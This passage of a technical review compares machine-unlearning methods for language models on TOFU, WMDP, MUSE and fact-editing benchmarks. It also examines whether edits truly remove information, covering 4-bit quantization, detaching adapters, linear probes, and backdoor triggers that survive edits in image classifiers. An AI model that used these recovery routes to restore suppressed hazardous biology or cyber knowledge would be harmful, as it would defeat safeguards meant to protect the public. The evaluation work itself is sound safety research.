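| ZeroUnlearn | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| GROM | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

GROM has the highest utility of the unlearned models on both tasks. It also forgets considerably more than the reference model. On forget05, ROME comes closest to the reference model's forgetting score, with a 0.05 loss in utility.

GROM's utility on forget05 was unchanged, but it had other losses besides the drop in retained ROUGE-L mentioned earlier. ROUGE-L on real authors fell from 0.93 to 0.72, and the probability of the correct answer on retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.78. Utility stayed the same because it is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its lowest components, and some of those rose slightly. For example, answer probability on real authors rose from 0.44 to 0.49, enough to cancel a fall from 0.91 to 0.75 in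 another component.

SimNPO lost different knowledge than GROM did. On forget05, SimNPO kept a ROUGE-L of 0.90 on both real authors and world facts, but only 0.54 on retained authors, where GROM kept 0.83. The smaller model showed the same pattern on forget10. GROM's retain keys come from answers about TOFU's retained authors, so its sample doesn't cover real authors or world facts. Adding general text to the sample might protect that knowledge better, though Batorski and colleagues did not test this on TOFU.

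AlphaEdit's result on forget05 depends on the measure. Its answers had a ROUGE-L of 0.06 against the correct ones, about as low as GROM's, but its extraction strength was 0.92, barely below the unedited model's 0.95. The model could still complete nearly all of a forgotten answer when given the beginning, so the edit had mainly changed how the answer starts.

ZeroUnlearn, designed for a few dozen facts, had the lowest utility on both tasks, which have 200 and 400 questions to forget.

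### How far UUE is from a retrained model

Batorski and colleagues do not report forget quality, but Wang and colleagues do for UUE. On forget05, UUE left Phi-1.5B with scores close to those of the reference model. Utility was 0.500 (reference 0.507), ROUGE-L on forget questions was 0.40 (reference 0.43), and ROUGE-L on retained questions was 0.91 (reference 0.92). The scores were less close on Llama-2-7B, with a utility of 0.579 (reference 0.561) and a ROUGE-L on forget questions of 0.48 (reference 0.40).

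Forget quality was only $2.6\times10^{-7}$ for Phi-1.5B and $4.5\times10^{-8}$ for Llama-2-7B. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test therefore easily distinguishes the edited models from the reference models, even where their average scores nearly coincide.

These p-values look far worse than UUE's 0.054 on forget01, but most of the difference comes from the number of questions. If both models answer $n$ questions and $g$ is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions of truth ratios, then approximately

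$$p \approx 2e^{-ng^2}, \qquad g \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}}.$$

The p-values reported for Phi-1.5B imply that UUE reduced the gap to the retrained model by about a quarter on both tasks, from about 0.40 to 0.30 on forget01 and from 0.38 to 0.28 on forget05. On forget01, which has 40 questions, any gap up to about 0.30 passes the usual threshold of 0.05. On forget05, which has 200, the gap has to be below about 0.14. UUE's result on forget01 is therefore weak evidence that it came close to retraining.

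UUE still had the best forget quality in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where negative preference optimization (NPO) reached only about $5\times10^{-15}$ on forget05 with Llama-2-7B. *Nullify* reprints figures for the chat version of the same model from the paper that introduced SimNPO, where NPO has a forget quality of 0.79 and SimNPO 0.99. The two NPO models had clearly unlearned to different degrees. Wang and colleagues' version had a ROUGE-L of 0.58 on forget questions and 0.65 on retained authors, compared with 0.27 and 0.47 for the other.

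UUE has better forget quality than a weakly unlearned NPO model but much worse than a strongly unlearned one. It keeps far more of the retained answers than either, with a ROUGE-L of 0.89.

Wang and colleagues also ran a membership-inference attack on Phi-1.5B after forget01. They score it so that a higher AUC means the forget questions look more like text the model never saw. UUE raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.64, the highest value in their comparison. They treat this as supplementary evidence. They give no AUC for a retrained model, so the edit may have overshot.

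### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP provides the clearest evidence that unlearning reduces general capability. The last two columns show how much of each model's accuracy above chance (25% on both tests) remained after unlearning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Biology | MMLU | Biology above chance, left | MMLU above chance, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 73 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
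| | GROM | 29 | 55 | 8 | 75 |
| | NPO | 27 | 51 | 4 | 65 |
| | SimNPO | 25 | 44 | 0 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5B | Unedited | 53.3 | 43.9 | 100 | 100 |
| | UUE | 40.5 | 41.6 | 55 | 88 |
| | RMU | 45.7 | 41.0 | 73 | 85 |
| Zephyr-7B | Unedited | 64.5 | 60.8 | 100 | 100 |
| | UUE | 37.0 | 48.7 | 30 | 66 |
| | RMU | 40.9 | 42.4 | 40 | 49 |
| Yi-34B | Unedited | 75.3 | 72.6 | 100 | 100 |
| | UUE | 45.2 | 71.0 | 40 | 97 |
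| | RMU | 51.2 | 70.6 | 52 | 96 |

GROM removed nearly all of Llama-3-8B's measurable biology knowledge and a quarter of its above-chance MMLU performance. On Zephyr-7B, UUE removed a larger share of MMLU performance and left more of the biology knowledge intact. Part of that difference may come from the test, because Wang and colleagues' MMLU scores cover subjects close to the forgotten fields.

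The table omits Wang and colleagues' result for Llama-3-8B. They list the unedited model's accuracy as 47.2% on biology and 70.8% on cybersecurity, but Batorski and colleagues measured 73% on biology for the same model. The 47.2% and 70.8% look swapped, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

GROM's lead over the trained methods on WMDP is small. Its Final Score was 0.63, against 0.62 for NPO. It kept four more points of MMLU accuracy than NPO, but left two more points of the biology accuracy that unlearning was meant to remove. The comparison omits RMU, the method that inspired GROM's random-direction target for this test.

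Other work suggests that a loss of capability this large is avoidable. Ju and colleagues' NSRU, which combines a projector with gradient training, brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on biology and lowered its MMLU score by only about one point. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), two versions of SimNPO averaged about 27% accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions and scored 56% on MMLU. In Batorski and colleagues' comparison, SimNPO scored only 44% on MMLU.

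Even an MMLU score of 56% can overstate how much capability a model retains. The same SimNPO models scored between 29% and 34% when the questions contained short inserted word sequences. Neither Batorski and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a test of this kind, so it is unknown whether models with closed-form edits are equally sensitive to such insertions.

Biology accuracy near 25% is also ambiguous. The standard test has only four options, so it cannot distinguish a model that would decline to answer from one that guesses or no longer works properly. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12% of the time, a model unlearned with RMU 63%, and one unlearned with NPO 94%. The NPO model also often produced gibberish in free-form answers.

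### Long texts

On MUSE, GROM did well on the Books corpus and badly on News. On Books, it reduced verbatim memory of the Harry Potter novels from 99.6 to 2.4 (out of 100), while retained knowledge fell only from 67.0 to 65.6. With SimNPO, retained knowledge fell to 48.3. On News, GROM reduced verbatim memory from 58.3 to 15.7, but retained knowledge fell from 54.3 to 26.4, compared with 53.8 for the retrained model.

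GROM nevertheless has the best Final Score on News, at 55.9 compared with 49.8 for SimNPO. With $R$ for retained knowledge, $V$ for verbatim memory, $F$ for knowledge of the forget set and $L$ for privacy leakage in percent, the published scores follow from

$$\text{Final} = \frac{1}{2}\left[R + \frac{(100 - V) + (100 - F) + (100 - |L|)}{3}\right].$$

Losing half the retained knowledge lowered GROM's score by 14.0 points, but the improvement in privacy leakage, from −98.7 to −3.8, raised it by 15.8. Gradient ascent, which reduced retained knowledge to zero, scored 46.6, higher than the unedited model's 40.5.

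GROM's lead over SimNPO also depends on privacy leakage. SimNPO retained more knowledge (39.7) and less verbatim memory (2.3) than GROM, but its privacy leakage was 72.9. If we drop leakage and average the other two forget measures, SimNPO leads by 58.0 to 53.3. A developer might still prefer GROM if they have to hide whether the model trained on certain articles, but not if they need the model to answer questions about other news.

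The difference between the two corpora may come partly from tuning, since GROM's retain weight was much lower for News than for Books. GROM reduced knowledge of the forget set to 24.0 on News, below the retrained model's 33.3, but only to 36.9 on Books, above the retrained model's 28.9. A higher retain weight on News would probably have preserved more retained knowledge but led to less forgetting. Such a large loss of retained knowledge does not seem inevitable on News, since *Nullify* kept it at 51 by steering hidden states while the model runs.

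### Individual facts

Lin and colleagues tried to remove 1,000 facts with ZeroUnlearn-GD, the gradient-trained variant, and the results depended strongly on the dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, the method removed the old answers completely on MCF but badly damaged neighbouring facts. It had a much weaker effect on ZsRE.

Efficacy (lower is better) also fell more on MCF than on ZsRE in two other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 27.7 to 0.0 on MCF but only from 40.7 to 31.4 on ZsRE. In Qwen-3-4B, it fell from 14.9 to 0.4 on MCF and from 31.4 to 28.0 on ZsRE.

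ZeroUnlearn-GD had little or no advantage over AlphaEdit on MCF in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 0.5 in Llama and 0.4 in Qwen. It also preserved neighbouring facts better, with a specificity of 15.5 against ZeroUnlearn-GD's 13.3 in Llama, and 11.0 against 9.5 in Qwen.

The closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn, tested on small forget sets, had a weak effect on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. At the first of three difficulty levels, it lowered the score for old answers from 39.7 to 35.7. NPO applied to all the model's parameters gave 35.9, and the difference between the two methods is well within the variation between samples.

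Batorski and colleagues compared ZeroUnlearn and GROM directly on forget sets of 50 ZsRE facts, using the test code that Lin and colleagues had released. In Llama-3.2-3B, efficacy was 32.8 before editing, 27.9 after ZeroUnlearn and 3.5 after GROM. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40.4, 32.7 and 4.1. Specificity hardly changed with either method, and GROM's effect carried over to paraphrased prompts.

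This gap is large, but the closed-form update may not be its only cause. GROM edited only the language-model head here, and its target lowers the scores of the old answer's words, which is very close to what efficacy measures. Its retain set consisted of 1,000 other ZsRE facts, whereas Lin and colleagues protect general knowledge sampled from Wikipedia text. GROM's retain set was therefore much more similar to the facts in the specificity test.

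The ZeroUnlearn figures also match those in Lin and colleagues' paper to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Batorski and colleagues may have copied them instead of rerunning the method.

Lin and colleagues define efficacy as the average probability of the old answer, while Batorski and colleagues describe it as the percentage of prompts on which the model still predicts the old answer. Their scores are comparable if both papers computed them with the same code, but a score of 27.9 means something different under each definition.

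### Why the rankings differ

Some methods cannot run on some benchmarks. Fact-editing methods need each item as a subject, a relation and an object, so Batorski and colleagues left them out of the WMDP and MUSE comparisons, which use running text. Wang and colleagues left several baselines out of the WMDP comparison because they need questions and answers. A method can therefore rank first on WMDP without being compared against the same methods as on TOFU.

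The same name can also refer to different procedures. In *KUDA*, Fang and colleagues add a retain loss to both gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, so their gradient ascent is closer to what other papers call gradient difference. The gradient ascent in Batorski and colleagues' tables has no retain loss and destroys the model's retained knowledge. Fang and colleagues also adapted RMU to MUSE themselves, because no public implementation existed, and searched for its best settings.

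The choice of targets affects forgetting as much as the update rule does. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 MCF facts, ROME barely changed efficacy, which was 22.1 before editing and 21.9 after. But with the targets that Batorski and colleagues used on forget05, ROME suppressed the answers about as much as the reference model did.

Tuning probably favours the new method in each paper. Batorski and colleagues chose different edit strengths and retain weights for each benchmark, while their gradient baselines mostly followed released training recipes. Wang and colleagues searched for UUE's best settings but used published settings for the baselines where these existed. Published settings may suit another model or stop training at a different point. The stopping point largely determines how much the model forgets and how much capability it loses.

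A baseline's rank can change from task to task, even within one paper. In Batorski and colleagues' tests, gradient difference forgot the most on forget05 and the least on forget10. The two tasks used different models and different numbers of authors, so a method's rank on one is weak evidence of its rank on the other.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. GROM's lead on News depends on the privacy leakage measure. On forget05, AlphaEdit's forgetting appears nearly complete by ROUGE-L but nearly absent by extraction strength, and UUE scores well on ROUGE-L but poorly on forget quality. GROM and UUE cannot be ranked on TOFU without GROM's forget quality or UUE's extraction strength.

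### Results that hold across papers

All three groups found that their methods preserve more capability than plain gradient ascent. In Wang and colleagues' WMDP test, gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy to 24%, about chance, while UUE left it at 49%. In Lin and colleagues' tests on MCF, gradient ascent reduced specificity to zero and raised perplexity above 1,000 in the two Llama models. Gradient ascent is a weak baseline, however, because it has no term that protects retained data.

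Closed-form edits also preserve answers about TOFU's retained authors better than preference-based training does. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, retained ROUGE-L was 0.83 for GROM and 0.89 for UUE, compared with 0.47 to 0.65 for versions of NPO and 0.54 for SimNPO. However, SimNPO preserved more knowledge about real authors than GROM did.

Capability also fell on WMDP, where both GROM and UUE lowered MMLU accuracy in every model tested, by between 1.6 points on Yi-34B and 12 points on Zephyr-7B.

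Closed-form edits do not consistently outperform the best trained methods. GROM's advantage on WMDP is slight, UUE falls far short of the published forget quality of NPO and SimNPO, and ZeroUnlearn-GD often performs much like AlphaEdit. Running time is a more dependable reason to choose GROM, especially for long texts.

### The size of the models

The models in these tests range from about 1 billion to 34 billion parameters. Batorski and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion, Lin and colleagues 3 to 8 billion, and Wang and colleagues 1.5 to 34 billion. Newer tests of related methods have not used larger models. Fang and colleagues evaluated *KUDA* on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the largest model tested in *Nullify* also has 8 billion parameters.

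Batorski and colleagues suggest that GROM could make unlearning practical for larger models on limited hardware, where training is infeasible. Their timings make this plausible, but they did not test it.

The only evidence above 8 billion parameters is UUE's result on Yi-34B-Chat, which comes from one benchmark and compares UUE only with RMU. UUE lowered biology accuracy by 30 points and MMLU by only 1.6, a much better trade-off than on Zephyr-7B. But RMU, which uses no projector, also lost only 2 points of MMLU on Yi-34B-Chat, compared with 18 on Zephyr-7B. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the change of model rather than from UUE.

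Yi-34B also kept 40% of its above-chance accuracy in biology. Its MMLU score might have fallen further if Wang and colleagues had reduced biology accuracy to chance, as GROM nearly did on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

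## Whether the edited model has lost the information

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three senses in which a model can have "forgotten" some content. In behavioral suppression, the model no longer outputs the content. In representation-level attenuation, its hidden states no longer reveal the content. In true forgetting, it matches a retrained model. Suppression is enough against an attacker who only sends ordinary prompts. Attenuation makes recovery harder for an attacker who also knows the model's architecture or how the developer unlearned the content. Only true forgetting protects against an attacker who has the weights, and no family of methods in their survey achieves it.

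They present these as steps of increasing strength, but making the content unrecoverable from the hidden states can be a stricter requirement than matching a retrained model. A classifier retrained without cat pictures still learns features for dogs and horses that may be enough to separate cats from everything else. An edit that hid the cat class completely would go further than retraining. A provider answering a deletion request wants to match retraining, while a developer worried about misuse of released weights may want the hidden states to reveal even less.

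### What an edit leaves in place

An edit to a weight matrix cannot change anything the model computes before that matrix. When GROM edits layers 11 to 15 of the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the eleven blocks below them still process a prompt as before, as do the attention part and the first half of the MLP in layer 11. The forget keys at layer 11 are therefore unchanged, so a classifier trained on them would score the same on the original and edited models. Editing only the final matrix leaves every hidden state unchanged.

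The answer may be gone from the model even if the keys are unchanged. If the down-projection works as a lookup table, the key for "Where was this author born?" identifies the question, and $W$ supplies the city. Changing $W$ could then remove the city without changing the key, but only if the edited layers supply the fact. When Lin and colleagues traced facts through their models, the effect at the last token of the subject peaked in early layers, whereas GROM edits late layers on TOFU and MUSE. Earlier blocks may already have written part of the answer into the residual stream.

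GROM's target for these benchmarks also counteracts the memory instead of deleting it. The target is to lower the memorized word's logit by a set amount, regardless of how much the layer originally added to it. If a layer used to raise the logit by 3 and the edit reduces that contribution by 10, the layer now lowers the logit by 7. A layer that had only lost the fact would not lower it. On MUSE Books, verbatim memory is 2.4 after the edit, compared with 14.3 for the retrained model, so the edited model reproduces the novels' wording less than a model that never trained on them.

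### GROM's claim of removal

Batorski and colleagues nevertheless claim that GROM removes the content from the weights instead of masking it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Gradient-based unlearning often hides knowledge behind small changes to the weights.
2. Rounding the weights to 4 bits undoes small changes, so hidden content comes back.
3. After a GROM edit, the content does not come back.
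4. GROM has therefore removed it.

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and the original weight is 0.31, which rounds to 0.3. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.33, it still rounds to 0.3 and the change is lost, but if unlearning moves it to 0.12, it rounds to 0.1 and most of the change remains.

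The table gives results on MUSE Books, at full precision and then at 4 bits.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge, forget | Knowledge, retain | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 → 94.5 | 58.3 → 36.2 | 67.0 → 50.6 | −56.3 → −60.4 |
| Retrained | 14.3 → 14.1 | 28.9 → 24.5 | 74.5 → 62.1 | 0.0 → −3.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 72.5 | 0.0 → 34.0 | 48.3 → 52.4 | −19.8 → −59.4 |
| GROM | 2.4 → 2.9 | 36.9 → 29.4 | 65.6 → 45.1 | −0.2 → 2.1 |

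SimNPO's results support the first two steps. After rounding to 4 bits, three of its four scores were within about two points of the rounded original model's, and most of the verbatim memory had returned. Batorski and colleagues write that retained knowledge drops at 4 bits for every method, but SimNPO's rose here and on MUSE News (from 39.7 to 47.4). This rise strengthens their case because it suggests that rounding reversed much of the unlearning, along with the damage unlearning had done to retained knowledge.

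The third step holds for verbatim memory. After rounding to 4 bits, GROM's verbatim memory score hardly changed on Books. On News it fell from 15.7 to 13.5, while SimNPO's rose from 2.3 to 38.7. GROM's edit is plausibly robust to rounding because it makes the whole change in four matrices instead of spreading it over the network. This robustness is useful in itself, since many people run models at 4 bits.

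The knowledge scores are less clear. Even before rounding, the edited model scored higher on forget-set knowledge than the retrained model, so some knowledge had survived the edit. At 4 bits, its score was between those of the retrained and original models. Rounding also lowered the edited model's retained-knowledge score by 20.5 points, compared with 16.4 for the original model and 12.4 for the retrained one, so some of the drop in forget-set knowledge is probably general damage.

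The fourth step does not follow, because an edit can also hide content behind a large weight change. For example, an edit to the final matrix can lower the scores of the old answers with a change too large for rounding to undo. The answers then stay suppressed, even though the hidden states are the same as in a rounded copy of the original model. So while recovery at 4 bits shows that a method had only hidden the content, a lack of recovery is compatible with both removal and robust suppression.

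### The same problem solved without changing a weight

*Nullify*, from October 2026, solves nearly the same null-space problem as UUE but applies the result while the model runs. Here the columns of $K_f$ and $K_r$ are residual-stream states at the last token of each prompt. If a new prompt has the last-token state $h_\star$, the method shifts the state $h_t$ of every token in that prompt:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha M h_\star, \qquad M = D\,(NK_f)^\top\left(NK_f(NK_f)^\top + \mu I\right)^{-1}.$$

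It does this at ten layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, with a separate $M$ for each. The formula for $M$ is the closed form behind UUE, with $N$ projecting onto the 75% of directions that retained prompts use least. Every column of $D$ is the same vector $r$, which is the model's average state after forget questions followed by their memorized answers, minus its average state after the same questions followed by "I don't know". The strength $\alpha$ is $-2$, so the correction moves forget prompts away from answering and towards declining.

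Because the columns of $D$ are identical, the correction simplifies to

$$M h_\star = r\,(v^\top h_\star), \qquad v = \left(NK_f(NK_f)^\top + \mu I\right)^{-1}NK_f\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. At each layer, the operator thus computes one number, which measures how much the prompt resembles the forget prompts in directions that retained prompts barely use. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number. In effect, it is a soft filter that pushes suspicious prompts towards a refusal and leaves others nearly alone. No edit to a single weight matrix could reproduce it, because earlier tokens receive a shift that depends on the last one.

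On TOFU's forget05 task, *Nullify* reports a forget quality of 0.96 and a utility of 0.62, the same utility as the original and reference models. ROUGE-L on the forget questions was 0.38, against 0.39 for the reference. On forget10, forget quality was 0.58, with the same utility. UUE's forget quality on forget05 with Llama-2-7B was about $4\times10^{-8}$. By TOFU's main measure of forgetting, Nullify therefore comes far closer to retraining than UUE, which edits the layer's outputs through an adapter, even though Nullify leaves every memorized fact in the weights. Nullify preserved retained knowledge less well on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where ROUGE-L on retained authors fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

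The ablations show what $N$ and $r$ each contribute. Without the projector, utility on forget05 fell from 0.62 to 0.36 at that variant's best strength, $\alpha = -0.3$, and to 0.01 at $\alpha = -1$. With the projector but a random vector in place of $r$, utility was 0.60 and forget quality was 0.47, about half the full method's score but still far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Forget quality is a p-value, and with 200 questions these scores correspond to largest gaps between the truth-ratio distributions of about 0.05 for the full method and 0.085 for the random vector, which is a small difference. So an edit in a random direction, applied to a model that still holds all the facts, also passes the test.

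The researchers then sent the steered model about 11,200 prompts of six kinds designed to draw out the forgotten answers. Averaged over the six kinds, 9.5% of its outputs contained a correct answer, compared with 39.1% for the original model and 9.5% for the reference model. The steered model matched the reference only on average, leaking more on four kinds of prompt and less on two. In a separate test with plain questions, it leaked 25.3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the reference model. *Nullify* describes the method as suppressing access while the operator is active, and does not address attackers who can inspect the operator or switch it off.

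### Detachable edits and equal outputs

UUE falls between a runtime correction and a permanent edit, because its adapter $U$ is a weight matrix kept separate from the original weights. Wang and colleagues point out that removing the adapter restores the block's original computation. They count this as an advantage, because ordinary fine-tuning is hard to reverse. They also criticise methods that leave the model unchanged, because the knowledge may remain accessible. The same criticism applies to UUE if an attacker can detach the adapter.

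A developer could make the edit permanent with one matrix multiplication. The block's original output for a key $k$ is $Wk$, and the adapter changes it to $UWk$, so the developer could store $UW$ in place of $W$ and discard the adapter. Apart from rounding error, the merged model would give the same output as the model with the detachable adapter for every input.

The detachable and merged versions have forgotten equally for a user who can only send prompts, since no prompt can tell them apart. They differ for someone who receives the files, because the detachable version contains the complete original model. The merged version does not contain it as a separate part, but merging alone need not destroy any information. If $U$ is invertible, $UW$ maps two keys to different outputs exactly when $W$ does.

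A company could therefore rely on a detachable edit if it serves the model from its own computers and nobody can bypass the edit, but not if it releases the weights.

### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

The same point holds for any score computed from a model's outputs, as Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove with a simple construction. Let $g(x) = Vh_g(x) + b$ be any model, where $h_g(x)$ is its last hidden state and $V$ its final matrix. Let $h_o(x)$ be the last hidden state of the original model, before unlearning. Now build a larger model that computes both:

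$$\tilde g(x) = \begin{pmatrix} V & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_g(x) \\ h_o(x)\end{pmatrix} + b = g(x).$$

The zero block keeps the original model's features from affecting the output. If $g$ is the retrained model, $\tilde g$ matches it on every output test, including forget quality and membership inference. But the last hidden state of $\tilde g$ still contains everything the original model computed there.

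The proof shows that good output scores cannot establish that the information is gone. It does not show that GROM or UUE hides information this way, and such a model would have to be built deliberately. Outputs can still show that information remains, as when a model reliably states a fact that no retrained model could know. The proof also relies on the freedom to add features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that enough outputs determine the weights of a linear layer fitted by ridge regression on known features.

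Output tests also cover only a sample of inputs. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that unlearned image classifiers can still recognize slightly altered forget images that a retrained classifier gets wrong.

Membership inference also relies on outputs, so it has the same limits. On forget01, which has no retrained baseline, UUE's AUC was 0.64, only slightly above RMU's 0.61. Wang and colleagues do not offer this result as a privacy guarantee.

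GROM's privacy leakage is measured against a retrained baseline, and it was close to zero on Books at both precisions. This is better evidence than UUE's that the outputs do not reveal the training data, at least to the attack used in this measurement.

### What probes find inside image classifiers

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a model's frozen hidden states. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* used probes to test image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes, training each probe on images from every class, including the forgotten one. The table gives the probes' accuracy on one forgotten class, in percent. With their own final layers, all the models except the original classified at most 2% of that class's images correctly.

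| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 46.4 |
| Training on random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| Deep Unlearning | 61.8 | 67.0 | 60.4 |

On CIFAR-10, training on random labels made the network stop naming the forgotten class, but a probe still identified the class almost as well as in the original model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* traces this to the final layer. The hidden states of the forgotten class still form a cluster, but the class's row in the final matrix no longer points towards it. Applying several unlearning methods to the final layer alone usually gave output scores about as good as applying them to the whole network.

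The probe also scored high on the retrained models, and on CIFAR-100 it scored higher on the retrained model than on the original. The retrained models had never seen the forgotten class, so the features they learned from other classes must have been enough for the probe to recognize it. A high probe score is therefore evidence of leftover information only if it exceeds the score on a retrained model.

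Deep Unlearning, the closed-form method of Kodge and colleagues, scored below that baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but well above it on Tiny-ImageNet. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* treats a score below the baseline as an improvement on retraining, but such a score overshoots if the goal is to match a retrained model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare each layer's scores with the range of scores from several models retrained with different random seeds. They used 14 methods to make a small network forget the digit 3, and almost all of them reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. In a test of how well a new final layer could relearn the digit, gradient-based methods tended to score above the retrained models' range, while projection edits scored below it. No approximate method scored within the range on every probe.

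The paper's own closed-form projection edit removes the directions in which forget states differ most from retained ones, relative to the spread of the retained states. A linear probe explained only 1.4% of the variance in the "forget or retain" label at the edited layer, but 46% one layer later.

A linear probe can miss differences that do not show up in the averages. Suppose the retained states are all at 0 and the forget states are split evenly between $+1$ and $-1$. Both groups average 0, so a linear fit explains nothing. A later layer that computes the absolute value would separate them perfectly.

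Information can also survive in the layers before the edited one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained classifiers with backdoors, then edited either the last layer or a middle one, whichever did better on validation data. For the edit, they used the 10% of poisoned images that a defender might know about. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, depending on the trigger. To see what an edit to the last layer leaves behind, they trained a new last layer on the features that feed into it. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the same test on a clean model. With a blended noise image as the trigger, it succeeded 100% of the time, but the clean model also reached 58%, so here again the high baseline makes the result weaker evidence that the information survived.

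Neither of these studies tested language models, so we have no direct measurement of what GROM or UUE leaves in the hidden states. Such a measurement would be feasible for TOFU, because each reference model needs only a fine-tuning run. Until someone makes it, caution is reasonable, because Shankar and colleagues report that people have recovered supposedly unlearned information from language models. Closed-form edits are not guaranteed to prevent this.

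### When deletion equals retraining

A match with retraining can be proved from the way a model was computed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build classifiers with fixed features and fit only the last layer, by ridge regression. For features $k$ and labels $y$, the fitted matrix is

$$W = B(G + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad G = \sum kk^\top, \quad B = \sum yk^\top.$$

To delete a record, they subtract its $kk^\top$ from the sum $G$ and its $yk^\top$ from the sum $B$, then solve again. Retraining without the record would produce the same sums, so the result is exactly the retrained model. They extend this method to training procedures that also choose $\lambda$ and label additional images automatically. The results matched full retraining for all 2,400 deletion requests, up to rounding error.

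MEMIT's derivation assumes that the down-projection of a language model is a least-squares solution of this kind. If it were, and if the keys did not depend on the forgotten data, subtracting a fact's contribution from the sums would delete the fact exactly. But gradient descent trained both the down-projection and the earlier layers that produce the keys. The image classifiers have a similar problem. The guarantee covers every weight when the features are designed by hand, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then only 49%. Using features from a large pretrained network raises accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee does not cover the data that trained that network.

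Even exact deletion can expose the person who asked for it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an attacker the models from before and after a deletion, the attacker picked out the deleted records with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.98. The difference between the two models is given by a formula that depends on the deleted data, and so is GROM's $\Delta W$. Anyone with both versions of an edited model can compute $\Delta W$ by subtracting one from the other.
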